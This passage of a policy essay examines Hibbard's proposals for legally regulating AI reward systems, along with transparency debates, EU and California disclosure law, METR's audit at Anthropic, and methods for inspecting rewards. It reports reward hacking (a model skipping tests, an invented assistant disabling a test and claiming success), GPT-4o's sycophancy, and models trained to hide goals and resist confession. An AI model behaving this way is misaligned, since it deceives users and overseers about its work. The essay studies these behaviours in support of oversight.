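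These are sensible repairs, and each removes a particular failure that Hibbard or a critic had noticed. In 2006 Yudkowsky dismissed a similar list of conditions as "rearranging deck chairs on the Titanic". That was unfair to the rule about the dead, which closes a gap, but Yudkowsky had reason to doubt that the list was complete. Hibbard did not claim that it was. He said he would intervene if anyone tried to build a superintelligence from his 2001 paper, and that no design could do much better than being "more likely" to be friendly.

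### Loosemore's defence

Richard Loosemore, a researcher at Wells College in New York State, sided with Hibbard. In *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, Loosemore (2014) argued that the smiley-face story and others like it depend on a hidden assumption, which he called the "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility". Under this assumption, the machine treats any conclusion it reaches, such as that it should drug everyone, as beyond doubt. Loosemore thought a superintelligent machine would know that its reasoning can go wrong, so it could not coherently reply "I don't care" if its programmers told it that the plan came from a design error.

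Loosemore suggested adding code that compares the machine's goals with what the programmers said they intended. Yudkowsky had considered such a check in 2011 and objected that a machine could pass it by rewiring the programmers' brains. Loosemore asked why a machine with orders to consult its programmers first would rewire them before asking. He also thought such disasters applied to AI that reasons by strict logic from explicit goals, a type nobody had made work at a human level. He thought a mind that balances many weak constraints at once, as he believed human brains do, would take the context into account.

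Loosemore is persuasive about beliefs, since a machine that learns its calculations are unreliable should trust its conclusions less. A reward is different, because a machine can correctly predict that its designers wanted something else and still act to raise its score. Similarly, a person may know that a taste for sugar evolved to steer our ancestors towards nutritious food and still eat cake. Luke Muehlhauser, then head of the Singularity Institute, made the same point to Hibbard in the *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI* (2012). He agreed that a superintelligence would be capable of learning human values, "but capability does not imply motivation". Loosemore's checking code might supply the motivation, but it would be an addition to the reward that Hibbard's draft prescribed.

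### The error Hibbard admitted

By the time Loosemore defended him, Hibbard had given up the idea. In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column* (Hibbard, September 2012), he acknowledged that his machine would raise its reward "by modifying humans" to make them easier to satisfy. He said the error affected his publications of 2001, 2004 and 2008, including the version based on long-term life satisfaction. He credited the AI theorists Marcus Hutter and Daniel Dewey with describing the general problem. He still rejected the smiley-face argument but called it moot.

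An invented case illustrates the error. A machine looks after a lonely woman and can do one of three things for her. For each option, it predicts the score, from 0 to 1, that the happiness classifier will give her in each of the next three months. The last column, which the machine does not use, shows what she thinks today of the life each option would lead to.

| Action | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Total | Her rating today |
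|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help her see her friends again | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 2.00 | 0.80 |
| Give her a euphoric drug | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 1.55 | 0.20 |
| Alter her brain so that she is content in an empty room | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 2.70 | 0.05 |

A machine that looks only one month ahead gives her the drug. A machine that adds up all three months ranks the drug last, as Hibbard predicted in 2003, but ranks the brain alteration first. An inspector who compared this machine's reward with the draft law would correctly find no violation, because happiness is its only reward, experts trained the classifier, and the classifier correctly identifies the woman as content.

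This error is closer to the drug objection than Hibbard's note suggests. He had answered Schoon and Yudkowsky by appealing to long-term happiness, but that answer fails once a machine can make lasting changes to people. In May 2003 he had even welcomed a mild form of such changes, hoping that machines would learn that tolerant people are happier and would promote tolerance. Most people would accept machines promoting tolerance and reject the empty room, but both raise the reward by changing the person.

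Hibbard, in *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors*, the paper he offered as a replacement, divided the work between two agents. The first builds a model of the world, including the values of each person in it, but takes no action beyond reporting the model. Separate AI agents of human level, which Hibbard assumes are safe, talk to people on its behalf. The second agent does act, and it uses the model to ask how people would rate each possible future. The design depends on which version of a person gives the rating. In simplified notation, with *u* for a person's values, Hibbard replaced

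*u*(later self) applied to the future life

with

*u*(present self) applied to the future life.

The agent can still alter people, but it gains nothing by making their later selves easier to please. The last column of the table now determines the agent's choice, so it helps the woman see her friends. Hibbard also did not allow the list of people whose ratings count to change, so that the agent could not gain by creating new people who are easily satisfied.

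Hibbard wrote that the agent should update its model from time to time because values change and children are born, but he warned that letting its goals change could be risky. He also acknowledged that a simulated person only pictures a future and does not live it. He offered no proof that the agent would avoid all unintended behaviour.

The design also moved away from the kind of reward the draft law described. In Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), the agent values states of the world as its model represents them, rather than its raw observations. Hibbard wanted to prevent self-delusion, in which an agent tampers with its observations to get a high score. A score based on smiling faces seen by a camera is an obvious target for such tampering.

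### Two rewards that failed in 2025

These problems are called reward misspecification, which means that a machine can raise its reward through behaviour its designers did not want. This already happens in systems that are not superintelligent. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, with an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts and encouraged their anger, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI said the added signal had probably weakened the main reward, which had been holding flattery in check. Automated evaluations and trials with users had looked good, although some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off.

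This reward is probably among the closest modern ones to Hibbard's. It counted signs of human approval, and the model learned to produce those signs with no power over its users except conversation.

The other case bears on whether a machine that understands what people mean will also do it. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (Baker et al., 2025) describes an OpenAI model that was trained to write software and rewarded when its code passed a set of tests. The model found ways to get the reward without solving the problem, by ending the test program early or skipping the tests. In the reasoning it wrote before acting, it sometimes stated the plan in words such as "Let's hack". Hibbard and Loosemore expected intelligence to rule out such obvious misreadings of a goal. This model could evidently tell cheating from solving the problem, and it cheated because cheating earned the reward.

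Engineers can fix a faulty test or withdraw a faulty update fairly quickly once they notice the problem, but a legislature would need much longer to correct a reward it had written into a statute.

### Naming, forbidding or prescribing a procedure

If Congress had passed Hibbard's draft in 2003, every developer of a covered machine would have been legally required to build in the mistake that he acknowledged nine years later. The draft required happiness to be the only initial reward, with a classifier trained by experts. Read literally, it would have banned his own later improvements, as well as any large model that learns to program by passing tests. His 2004 design instead used people's agreement as a reward for learning to recognise happiness. In 2005 he wrote that machines would also need a reward for predicting the world accurately. His 2012 agents had no happiness classifier.

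Hibbard nevertheless had a good reason for wanting a named reward. On 9 May 2003, he objected that SIAI's guidelines relied on words such as "valid", "good" and "mistaken" without defining them. He wrote that wealthy organisations would be "free to define them in any way that serves their purposes". A company could describe a machine as friendly because it served the company's customers, or even its shareholders. Naming the reward gives an official something definite to look for.

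Yudkowsky admitted to Hibbard that his theory was incomplete. But he thought a machine should be capable of moral improvement, as people are, and warned against giving it "a morality frozen in time". SIAI later proposed that a machine should work out what humanity as a whole would want, which it called collective volition. In *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, Hibbard (2005) granted that this removed the undefined words, but pointed out that SIAI had not explained how its machine would recognise human emotions reliably if, as SIAI claimed, other machines could not.

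Both men identified a real danger in drafting a law. Careful developers have to repeat the legislature's mistakes if the definition is precise, but careless or selfish ones can do as they like if it is loose.

A law could forbid some wrong rewards instead of defining the right one. Hibbard's texts suggest candidates, such as corporate profit, success in war and the machine's own interests. Legislators can agree that these are bad without agreeing on what is good, and a ban leaves researchers free to try better designs. But a ban is easy to get around. A company that may not reward profit can reward purchases or time spent with the product, and say that it is measuring satisfaction. A ban on selfish rewards also does not prevent selfish behaviour. In his 2002 paper, Hibbard expected machines to develop some interests of their own as a means of serving people, and he thought these would be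 safe because they were subordinate to that purpose. By 2012 he recognised that a machine with an apparently harmless goal might take resources from humans to pursue it. A list of forbidden rewards drafted before 2025 would also probably have omitted a thumbs-up button.

The law could instead prescribe a procedure. A developer would have to write down each reward and what it is meant to achieve. People from outside the company would then look for ways to raise the reward without achieving that purpose, repeating the search whenever the developer changed the reward or the machine became more capable. The developer would also have to report failures, including those found after release. Such a law would not require anyone to know the right reward in advance, and it would have allowed Hibbard to correct his mistake as soon as he found it.

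Hibbard's charge against SIAI applies to procedures too. If a company may decide what its reward is for and how much cheating is acceptable, it can follow every step and still approve whatever it already planned to build. The GPT-4o case also shows that testing for faults is of little use if the company doesn't have to act on what testers report. The regulator therefore needs the power to set the pass mark and to stop a release. It should probably also be able to ban a reward that has caused harm, as regulators ban chemicals found to be toxic. This keeps the main advantage of a list of forbidden rewards without requiring a legislature to foresee every entry.

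Hibbard's later writings fit this kind of law better than they fit his draft. In 2005 he said that a political process must ultimately settle what machines value. In the 2012 dialogue he told Muehlhauser that nobody could write an accurate summary of human values. A statute that names a reward is an attempt at such a summary. He compared the task to machine translation, where programs that learned from large amounts of real language had done better than rules written by linguists. In *"Human Compatible" and "Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors"*, Hibbard (2019) still called for mandatory standards, and suspected that one aim of the many voluntary codes of AI ethics was to take their place. But he now thought it most important that developers be open about how their systems work and what they are used for.

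## Disclosing the design, to inspectors or to everyone

A rule about rewards can be enforced only if someone outside the company sees the design. In his message of 29 May 2003, Hibbard wanted inspectors to review every design for compliance. The US National Academies of Engineering and Science, which advise the government on technical questions, would oversee the inspectors. In licensed projects outside government, the inspectors would work inside the design teams. He did not mention publishing the designs, but five years later, in the workshop paper *Open Source AI*, he wanted AI designs to be open source so that anyone could study them.

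### The case for open designs

In the 2008 paper, Hibbard starts with people who act on behalf of others, as elected officials do for voters and corporate leaders do for shareholders. Such people may serve themselves instead, and the usual protection is to show their decisions to those they represent. Hibbard argued that the designers of superhuman AI, and those who control the money and computers behind it, represent all of humanity "whether they like it or not", because the results will affect everybody. Law and public opinion did not recognise this, so the designers might feel no duty to humanity. He wanted both to change, and thought that the duty would then include disclosing the design. In the 2015 interview with Muehlhauser, he added test results to what developers should make public.

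The comparison supports disclosure short of full publication. An auditor reads a company's invoices in confidence and publishes an opinion, and most shareholders are content with that without reading the invoices themselves. But an auditor acts on others' behalf and may become too friendly with the company. Hibbard (2016), in *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, thought this likely with AI because the subject's complexity makes it ideal for regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to control its own regulator. He thought an informed public could prevent it.

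Hibbard's example was Volkswagen, which sold diesel cars with software that recognised an official emissions test and fully reduced pollution only during the test. He wrote that trade secrecy let the company misrepresent what the software did. The case is a good reason not to accept a company's own description of its product, but a weaker reason for publication, since an inspector with the right to read the code could also have caught the deception.

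Hibbard's argument about errors does favour a large audience. If nobody can guarantee that a design will stay friendly to humans, he wrote, the next best approach is for as many intelligent people as possible to look for flaws. Suppose each reader has one chance in ten of noticing a particular flaw, independently of the others. The chance that they all miss it is

0.9^5 ≈ 59% for five inspectors, and 0.9^50 ≈ 0.5% for fifty readers.

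The real gain is smaller, because people with the same training tend to overlook the same things, and many published programs have hardly any readers. The Heartbleed bug, which let attackers read passwords from web servers, remained in a widely used open-source program for about two years. Someone who suspects a flaw in an AI design may also need a very large computer to confirm it.

Hibbard also thought openness would improve the politics. He expected a fierce debate about AI, and believed open designs would reassure people that they, and experts they trusted, had a part in the decisions. He found SIAI's position puzzling because Yudkowsky wanted strict constraints on AI designs but had expressed contempt for politics. Hibbard asked who would enforce the constraints if not governments, and wondered whether SIAI meant to build an AI that would take control before governments could react.

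Hibbard's evidence for the political benefit came from Vis5D, his program for viewing data in three dimensions, which he released as open source in 1989. The trouble he had feared never came, and users surprised him with their generosity, while a proprietary system in his department caused mistrust. He called this evidence anecdotal. It also comes from a program that nobody could use to dominate other people, whereas he feared that AI could be used that way.

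### Whether anyone can prove an AI friendly

The argument about errors depends partly on a 2006 dispute. Yudkowsky hoped for an AI design that could be mathematically proven friendly, even as the AI kept changing itself. Shane Legg, an AI researcher who later co-founded DeepMind, answered in a blog post that such a proof was impossible. According to Hibbard, Legg showed that nobody can prove what an AI will be able to achieve in the physical world. Yudkowsky replied that he wanted to prove only that the AI would keep its friendly intentions, whatever it managed to achieve.

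Hibbard sided with Legg. He argued that an AI's intentions have to exist in some physical machine, so a proof that they will last must include a proof that the AI can maintain that machine. If Legg was right, no such proof exists.

But Yudkowsky's proposed theorem was that the AI will always try to be friendly if its chips work as they should. Proofs of this kind are possible for simpler programs. A programmer can prove that a new chess program will never make an illegal move as long as the computer works, even though nobody can prove that it will beat the world champion. Such a proof guarantees nothing about a machine with a faulty chip, as Hibbard said, but he was wrong to conclude that it proves nothing about what the program tries to do.

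Legg's proof also turned out not to be solid, according to the blogger Artir in *On the Possible Futility of Friendly AI Research*. Artir still doubted that anyone could prove an AI friendly "everywhere and always", and cited a later result from Legg's doctoral thesis that very powerful prediction programs exist but cannot be discovered through mathematical analysis. A reader commented that one could take an AI's power as given and prove only that if it is powerful, it is safe. This would avoid Legg's obstacle but still require an exact definition of "safe".

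Hibbard's argument for having many people check a design holds whichever of them was right. He pointed out that mathematical proofs often contain errors, and that somebody must check that the actual design meets the conditions of the proof. Proof-checking software can now find many of those errors by verifying each step. More readers would still help with the questions it cannot judge, such as whether the definition of friendliness is the one people want and whether the machine that was built matches the one in the proof.

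### The careless and the malicious

*Should AI Be Open?* (2015), an essay on the blog Slate Star Codex, makes the best-known case against open designs. In its thought experiment, a careful researcher, Dr. Good, discovers how to build a superintelligence and waits to build it until the safety work is done, but puts the findings on the internet. Dr. Amoral downloads them and runs them on a supercomputer. Openness therefore risks letting "the most careless person in the world" set the pace of AI research.

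Hibbard had answered this problem in 2008 by arguing that benign and competent people must build AI faster than the others, and that "good guy" AIs should then stop the "bad guy" AIs. Democratic governments controlled far greater technological resources than any other institution, so he expected them to build AI first even if everybody had the same design.

In his 2016 reply to the essay, Hibbard argued that the first human-level AI would need computing resources that only a few institutions had, so Dr. Amoral's project would be hard to hide and governments could stop it. He also asked how anyone knows that Dr. Good is good. In *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means*, Hibbard (2017) quoted Andrew Ng, then at the Chinese company Baidu, as saying that a company's data protects its lead and that better algorithms put it ahead by only a year or so.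 Hibbard concluded that giving algorithms to bad people would not help them much.

These replies work better for the first dangerous machine than for later ones. Computing costs fall, as the history of Hibbard's threshold N shows, and nobody can withdraw a design once it is on the internet. Dr. Good may also need a year to finish testing. A government racing against everyone who has its design would be tempted to skip the tests, and skipping them would make an accident more likely even if the government wins.

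Victoria Krakovna, an AI safety researcher, proposed a middle course in a reply to Hibbard (2016), in *Getting the word out about the petition*. She thought it very important for the public to know what AI is used for and how it works, but dangerous to publish the code of advanced systems, particularly "buggy code that could do harm in the hands of laypeople". Her distinction is even more useful now, because someone who wants to misuse a language model mostly needs its weights, and a company can explain what it rewarded without releasing them.

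### From open source to transparency

The petition was part of a campaign in which Hibbard spoke more often of transparency than of open source. In *Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Goertzel, Hibbard and colleagues asked for openness about how advanced AI is used and how it works. They thought this would help people replace "reflexive fear" of AI with rational consideration. Readers objected that big companies would buy up any small developer with a good idea. Goertzel answered in *Transparent AGI* (2016) that not every developer would sell, since some are already rich.

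In February 2017 Hibbard refused to sign the Asilomar AI Principles, a list of 23 guidelines from a conference in California. Two of them called for transparency, but only about the causes of harm and about judicial decisions, whereas Hibbard wanted everyone to know the "purpose and means" of all advanced AI systems. In 2018 he told On Wisconsin, his university's alumni magazine, that he wanted developers "to be required to disclose". Hibbard's list of his writings includes an opinion piece on AI transparency that *The New York Times* did not print in 2019 and an article that the *Times* and *The Guardian* rejected in 2023.

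Hibbard emphasised purpose because his greatest fear was still the machines' influence over people. A developer can disclose a system's purpose without publishing its code. If a company rewarded a chatbot whenever its users bought an advertiser's products, publishing one sentence saying so would let users know to treat its advice with suspicion, without giving Dr. Amoral anything of value.

### Nuclear weapons as a model

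Hibbard's two forms of disclosure imply different views of how AI compares with nuclear weapons. In 2003 he compared the strict version of his scheme to the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, and wanted international bodies like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. In 2008 he called nuclear weapons a bad analogy. He accepted that humanity had arguably gained from keeping their details secret, but argued that the elites who hold those secrets have good reasons not to use the weapons, which only kill and harm people. An elite with a secret AI, he thought, could use it selfishly every day and grow stronger.

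Hibbard soon returned to the comparison, speculating in a March 2016 message to a critic that AI transparency would be a matter of scale, "just as with weapons", and that inspections would depend on computing power. In 2017 he urged governments to look for secret AI projects as they look for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons.

IAEA inspectors keep track of nuclear material without publishing bomb designs, so inspection and secrecy are separate policies, and Hibbard could borrow the inspection and reject the secrecy. But secrecy makes the inspectors' work easier, because when few people know how to build a weapon, there are fewer people to watch. In 2003, Hibbard himself expected the police to find illegal AI projects partly through their need for expert designers, some of whom would inform on the others. Publishing the design reduces the need for those experts.

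In 2008 he also argued that AI differs from a bomb because its owners can use it to stop others from building their own AI. Only whoever is ahead can do this, and if everyone has the design, the lead depends almost entirely on who has the most computers. Open designs would therefore require stricter control of hardware than secret designs would.

### What an inspector would need in 2026

In 2003 one could picture the reward as the output of a single program, such as a game's score or Hibbard's happiness classifier. Companies that train language models now combine rewards from several sources, in a mix that depends on the task. When a model writes software, a test program can run the code. Advice can't be run, so a reward model estimates how people would judge it, or another language model grades it against a rubric, a written list of what a good answer should contain. Developers often subtract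 a penalty from the reward if the model drifts too far from an earlier version of itself.

In an invented case, a programming assistant has failed to fix a bug. It admits this in answer A, but in answer B it disables the failing test and reports success. Three graders score each answer from 0 to 1.

| Answer | Tests | Reward model | Honesty rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: admits the failure | 0 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
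| B: disables the test | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

If the developer counts honesty double, A scores 0 + 0.6 + 2.0 = 2.6 and B scores 1.0 + 0.8 + 0.2 = 2.0, so training encourages the admission. If all three graders count equally, A scores 1.6 and B scores 1.9, so training encourages the cheating. An official who had examined every grader but did not know how the developer combined their scores could not tell which behaviour the company was rewarding.

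The reward model is not something an official can read, either. To make one, developers show people pairs of answers, record which answer each person prefers, and train a neural network to give each answer a score *r* that predicts those choices. A common formula is

probability that a person prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*_A − *r*_B)).

An answer that scores 2 points more than another should therefore be preferred 88% of the time. The formula is short, but *r* is computed by a network with perhaps billions of weights. An inspector has to run the network on many answers to find out which kinds it scores highly, so the inspector needs a working copy as well as a description.

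An inspector would need quite a few items, and the reasons for keeping them from the public differ a good deal.

| Item | What it contains | Main reasons against publishing it |
|---|---|---|
| Written principles | How the model should behave, and what comes first when its aims conflict | Few, though details about refusals may help people get round them |
| Preference data | Pairs of answers and people's choices between them | Privacy, if the answers come from users' conversations, and the cost of collecting them |
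| Reward models | The networks that score answers | Rivals could train with them, and attackers could search for bad answers that score well |
| Graders and rubrics | Tests, marking programs and lists of criteria | Later models may learn the marking scheme from published copies |
| Training environments | The simulated offices, websites and computers where a model practises | High cost and value to rivals; some teach dangerous skills, such as breaking into networks |
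| Training logs | Which rewards applied when, with what weights, and how behaviour changed | They show a company's methods and how much computing it uses |

Written principles are the easiest item to publish, and Anthropic and OpenAI already publish theirs. They are also the least informative on their own, because a company can praise honesty in its principles and give it almost no weight in training. The logs are the best evidence of what a company actually rewarded, but companies are especially reluctant to release them.

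Trade secrets protect a company's investment, but Hibbard thought the stakes for humanity outweighed any loss of competitive advantage. His argument does not justify publishing an environment that teaches a model to attack computer networks, because publication would endanger the public he wanted to protect. Confidential disclosure to inspectors largely solves both problems, although each extra copy is another that could be stolen.

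### What the law now makes developers disclose

The European Union comes closest to requiring disclosure of the reward. Under the AI Act, developers of general-purpose models must prepare technical documentation and give it to the Commission's AI Office on request. Annex XI requires the documentation to include the training methods, the main design choices and "what the model is designed to optimise for". For models with systemic risk, developers must also describe their adversarial testing and any fine-tuning. Officials must keep trade secrets confidential. The public gets a summary of the content used for training, which mainly interests copyright holders.

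The Act exempts some open-source models from the documentation duty if they pose no systemic risk and the developer publishes the weights and information about the architecture and use. This exchange is odd for anyone interested in rewards, because a reader can't recover the reward from the weights.

The EU's code of practice, which developers may sign to show that they comply, adds further disclosures for models with systemic risk. Signatories give the AI Office a report on each such model, normally by the time they release it. In it, they describe how they trained the model and the principles it is meant to follow. They can leave sensitive details out of any version they publish.

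A developer could still meet the requirement in Annex XI with a very general answer. "Human preferences for helpful responses" would have fairly described GPT-4o's reward both before and after OpenAI added the thumbs-up signal that made the model flatter its users. The Commission can request more information and run its own evaluation of a model, with access to source code if necessary. But a reward model is a separate program from the model it helps to train, so a company might dispute whether that access covers the reward model.

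California requires more publication and less technical detail. Under SB 53, large developers must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks. With each new frontier model, they must also publish a report covering its intended uses, their risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators. They also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from models they use internally. They do not have to describe the reward in any of these documents.

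SB 53 has a useful rule about secrecy. A developer may redact what it publishes to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns permit. It must also keep the full text for five years, so an investigator can later compare it with the published version.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

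The most detailed recent example of confidential access was voluntary. In 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR kept a small team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff, inside the company from 12 August to 29 October. The team held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on test results, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

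Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) calls this "employee-like access". The company said it could not publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious people and some was commercially sensitive, "like compute or training information". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the visitors had company equipment and office space, and that Anthropic could require redactions. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says METR had already seen non-public information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for an earlier study.

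METR examined the pace of Anthropic's research rather than its rewards, but an inspector of rewards would face the same problem of what to tell the public. METR was free to publish its conclusion that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) begins with a notice that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR had kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

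The access still exposed something that outsiders could not have found. In August Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) describes a less certain private version of the same report. Its central estimate was just under 2. Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low, but called a factor above 2 plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from the company's models of 15 July were low, but said they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

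So a handful of visitors kept the company's public account more honest, which is what Hibbard wanted from transparency, but they could not replace the many readers he had in mind. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it. More readers would have helped most with this evidence, but the redactions kept them from seeing it.

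A company can also keep evidence from the public without redacting anything. When METR reviewed an Anthropic report on sabotage in March 2026, it worked from an unredacted copy and could describe what the public version left out. Anthropic's February report on automated research had no redactions, but it relied heavily on internal tests and a staff survey that the company had only summarised. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* did not consider whether leaving out the rest was appropriate. METR judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the survey's sample size and framing made it poor evidence about risk. A rule like California's, which makes developers explain redactions, would not have applied to evidence that was never in the document.

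A law on reward systems could close this gap by listing what every developer must account for, from principles to logs. The developer would give inspectors every item and publish an entry for each, though some entries might contain only a reason for withholding the details. The agency, rather than the developer, should have the final decision on what stays secret. Anthropic held that power over METR's findings about it. The agency could also set dates for the secrecy to end. Information that would help a rival catch up loses its value as methods spread, within a year or so if Ng was right about algorithms. The public could then read most of it. Environments that teach a model to break into computers would have to stay confidential for longer.

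## Inspecting a reward system and what the inspection can show

Inspectors who have the graders, the data and the logs still have to work out what these prove about the machine. On 10 May 2003, Yudkowsky rejected the assumption that government workers could look at an AI design and tell whether its morality was safe. Hibbard replied the next day that people already expect government workers to check the design and operation of nuclear plants, and that he had never claimed regulating AI would be simple.

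Two weeks later Hibbard answered a blunter version of the objection, that officials are "too stupid to understand designs". He called this "an ignorant prejudice" and pointed to the government scientists who worked on the Manhattan Project and those who find cures for diseases. In any case, he wrote, the designers would have to convince the inspectors.

This is a fair answer to the insult, but Yudkowsky's doubt was about the designs, and it applies to the designers too. An engineer can calculate from a reactor's drawings how hot its core will get. No comparable theory predicts a neural network's behavior from its weights, so a company cannot explain to an official what its own staff do not know. Even specialists in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a trained network, have turned away from trying to read whole networks. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced in *A Pragmatic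 Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's team had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to more practical problems. Lindsey (2026) described a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*.

Yudkowsky was right that nobody can look at a modern design and see its morality. But regulators can sometimes manage without this kind of understanding. Medicines agencies, for example, approve drugs on trial evidence even when nobody fully knows how the drugs work. Hibbard also had a smaller task in mind than Yudkowsky supposed. He proposed to control what shapes a machine's thoughts, including its reward and its teachers, but not the thoughts themselves. He wanted the teachers to be "well-adjusted people", publicly monitored and given the same screening as people who control major weapons.

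An inspector of a modern system might certify any of four claims:

1. The reward system that the developer disclosed is the one it used in training.
2. That reward system rewards what the developer says it rewards.
3. The trained model pursues what the reward system rewards, and nothing else.
4. This will remain true when the model is more capable or works in different circumstances.

A licence meant to keep people safe needs all four, but inspecting the reward system alone can establish only the first two.

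### Whether the disclosed system is the real one

A developer could show inspectors a harmless reward system and train with another. One check for this requires the developer to file a digital fingerprint of every grader, reward model and data set before training. A fingerprint is a short number that changes if anyone alters the file. During training, the developer regularly saves a copy of the model, called a checkpoint, and the random numbers used. Afterwards, inspectors repeat randomly chosen stretches of the run with the disclosed reward system and check whether they reach the developer's next checkpoint. They need the checkpoints, the training code and a lot of computing power. They also have to allow for small differences, because large numbers of chips working in parallel do not round their results in exactly the same way each time.

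Suppose a run has 1,000 stretches and the developer secretly used another reward in 10 of them. If the inspectors repeat 100 stretches, each dishonest one has a 90% chance of escaping, and the chance that all ten escape is about

0.9^10 ≈ 35%.

Even after rerunning a tenth of the training, the inspectors would miss the fraud about one time in three. They would probably do better to concentrate on stretches where the model's behaviour changed suddenly.

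The model can also change after the inspection. The company may train it further, or serve its customers a different model under the same name. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes a cryptographic check on this. A company commits itself to one model and can later prove that this model produced a particular response, without revealing the weights. According to Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), anyone can check the proof for a request of 1,024 tokens, or word fragments, in about 17 seconds. Producing a proof takes about 72 times the chip time of running the model normally. But if an agency demanded proofs for only a random one in every thousand responses, the company's computing would rise by about 7%.

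FlashProve is a prototype, and Anthropic does not promise that the published paper, the formal proofs and the running code agree in every detail. Even a perfect version would prove only which weights produced an answer. Inspectors would still have to repeat parts of the training to show which reward was used to train those weights.

### Whether the graders reward what they should

Once inspectors know that the reward system is genuine, they can test it like a measuring instrument. They write answers whose quality they know, including bad ones that might score well, and run them through the graders, combined as the developer combined them. Each bad answer that outscores a good one reveals a fault. Inspectors won't think of every way a bad answer could score well, so they should also train a test model on the rewards and see what it learns to do. They need working copies of all the graders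 and training environments to do this.

The method fails when a stronger model finds a trick that neither the inspectors nor their test model found. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent example from METR's tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model's intermediate submissions contained exploits that revealed information about a task's hidden tests. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had evaluated with the same setup. Someone who had tried those tests only on weaker models could easily have called them secure.

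### Why the reward does not settle the goal

Even if the reward system is genuine and gives points for exactly the right things, the trained model may not pursue those things. Training rewards behaviour, so two different goals that lead to the same behaviour in every training case earn the same reward.

Højmark and colleagues mention a well-known case in which a program learned to run to the right through a video game instead of collecting the coin that earned the reward. Suppose the coin is at the right-hand end of all 1,000 training levels and earns one point each time. A program that looks for coins and a program that simply runs right both score 1,000. If the designers move the coin in 20 of the levels, the coin-seeker still scores 1,000 and the runner scores 980, so training favours the coin-seeker only slightly. An inspector who fully understands this reward may still be completely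 wrong about what the program will do in a new level.

The weakest point of inspecting rewards alone is that a machine may not try to satisfy its reward. Hibbard's scheme depends on the prediction that it will, but the runner does not. His own theory allows for this problem, because he expected a machine's simple starting values to grow into many others. An inspector cannot find those later values in the written reward. Hibbard trusted that they would stay tied to the original ones, but he had no test to check this.

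Inspectors therefore have to examine the trained model as well. They can test it in situations where the intended goal and the goals it is likely to have learned instead would lead to different actions, search the training data for patterns it may have picked up, or study its internal activity. These methods require the weights, the training data and permission to modify copies of the model. Researchers have hidden goals in models to measure how well such searches find them.

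### Searching for a hidden goal

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues taught a model about supposed errors in how reward models score answers, such as extra points for recipes that contain chocolate. They trained it to exploit these errors and to hide that it was doing so. Four teams then tried to discover this hidden goal. Three succeeded, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues note in *AuditBench* (2026). Those three teams could study the model's weights and search its training data, while the fourth could only talk to the model.

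The result is encouraging for a licensing agency, but four teams are a small sample, and people who have learned the answer cannot repeat the test. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an AI investigator. They chose 14 behaviours, including flattery, secret loyalty to a country and opposition to AI regulation. They implanted each behaviour in copies of the same language model, either through example conversations or through documents that described it. They then trained each copy not to confess, using one of two methods. This produced 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

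The investigator, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned a model at length and then made ten guesses about what it was hiding. It succeeded if any one of them was right. Each model went through 16 investigations with each set of tools, and these are some of the average results:

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Altering the model's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |
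| Reading summaries of another AI auditor's test conversations | 30.9% |
| Supplying the first words of the model's answers | 51.6% |
| Making the model write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Making the model continue plain text | 58.0% |

The three best tools used a wide variety of prompts written by a second AI model. Without those prompts, they did no better than ordinary chat. None of the three involves looking inside the model, but they need control over the exact format of its input, which a public chat page does not give. An official with an ordinary customer's account could use only the methods in the first row.

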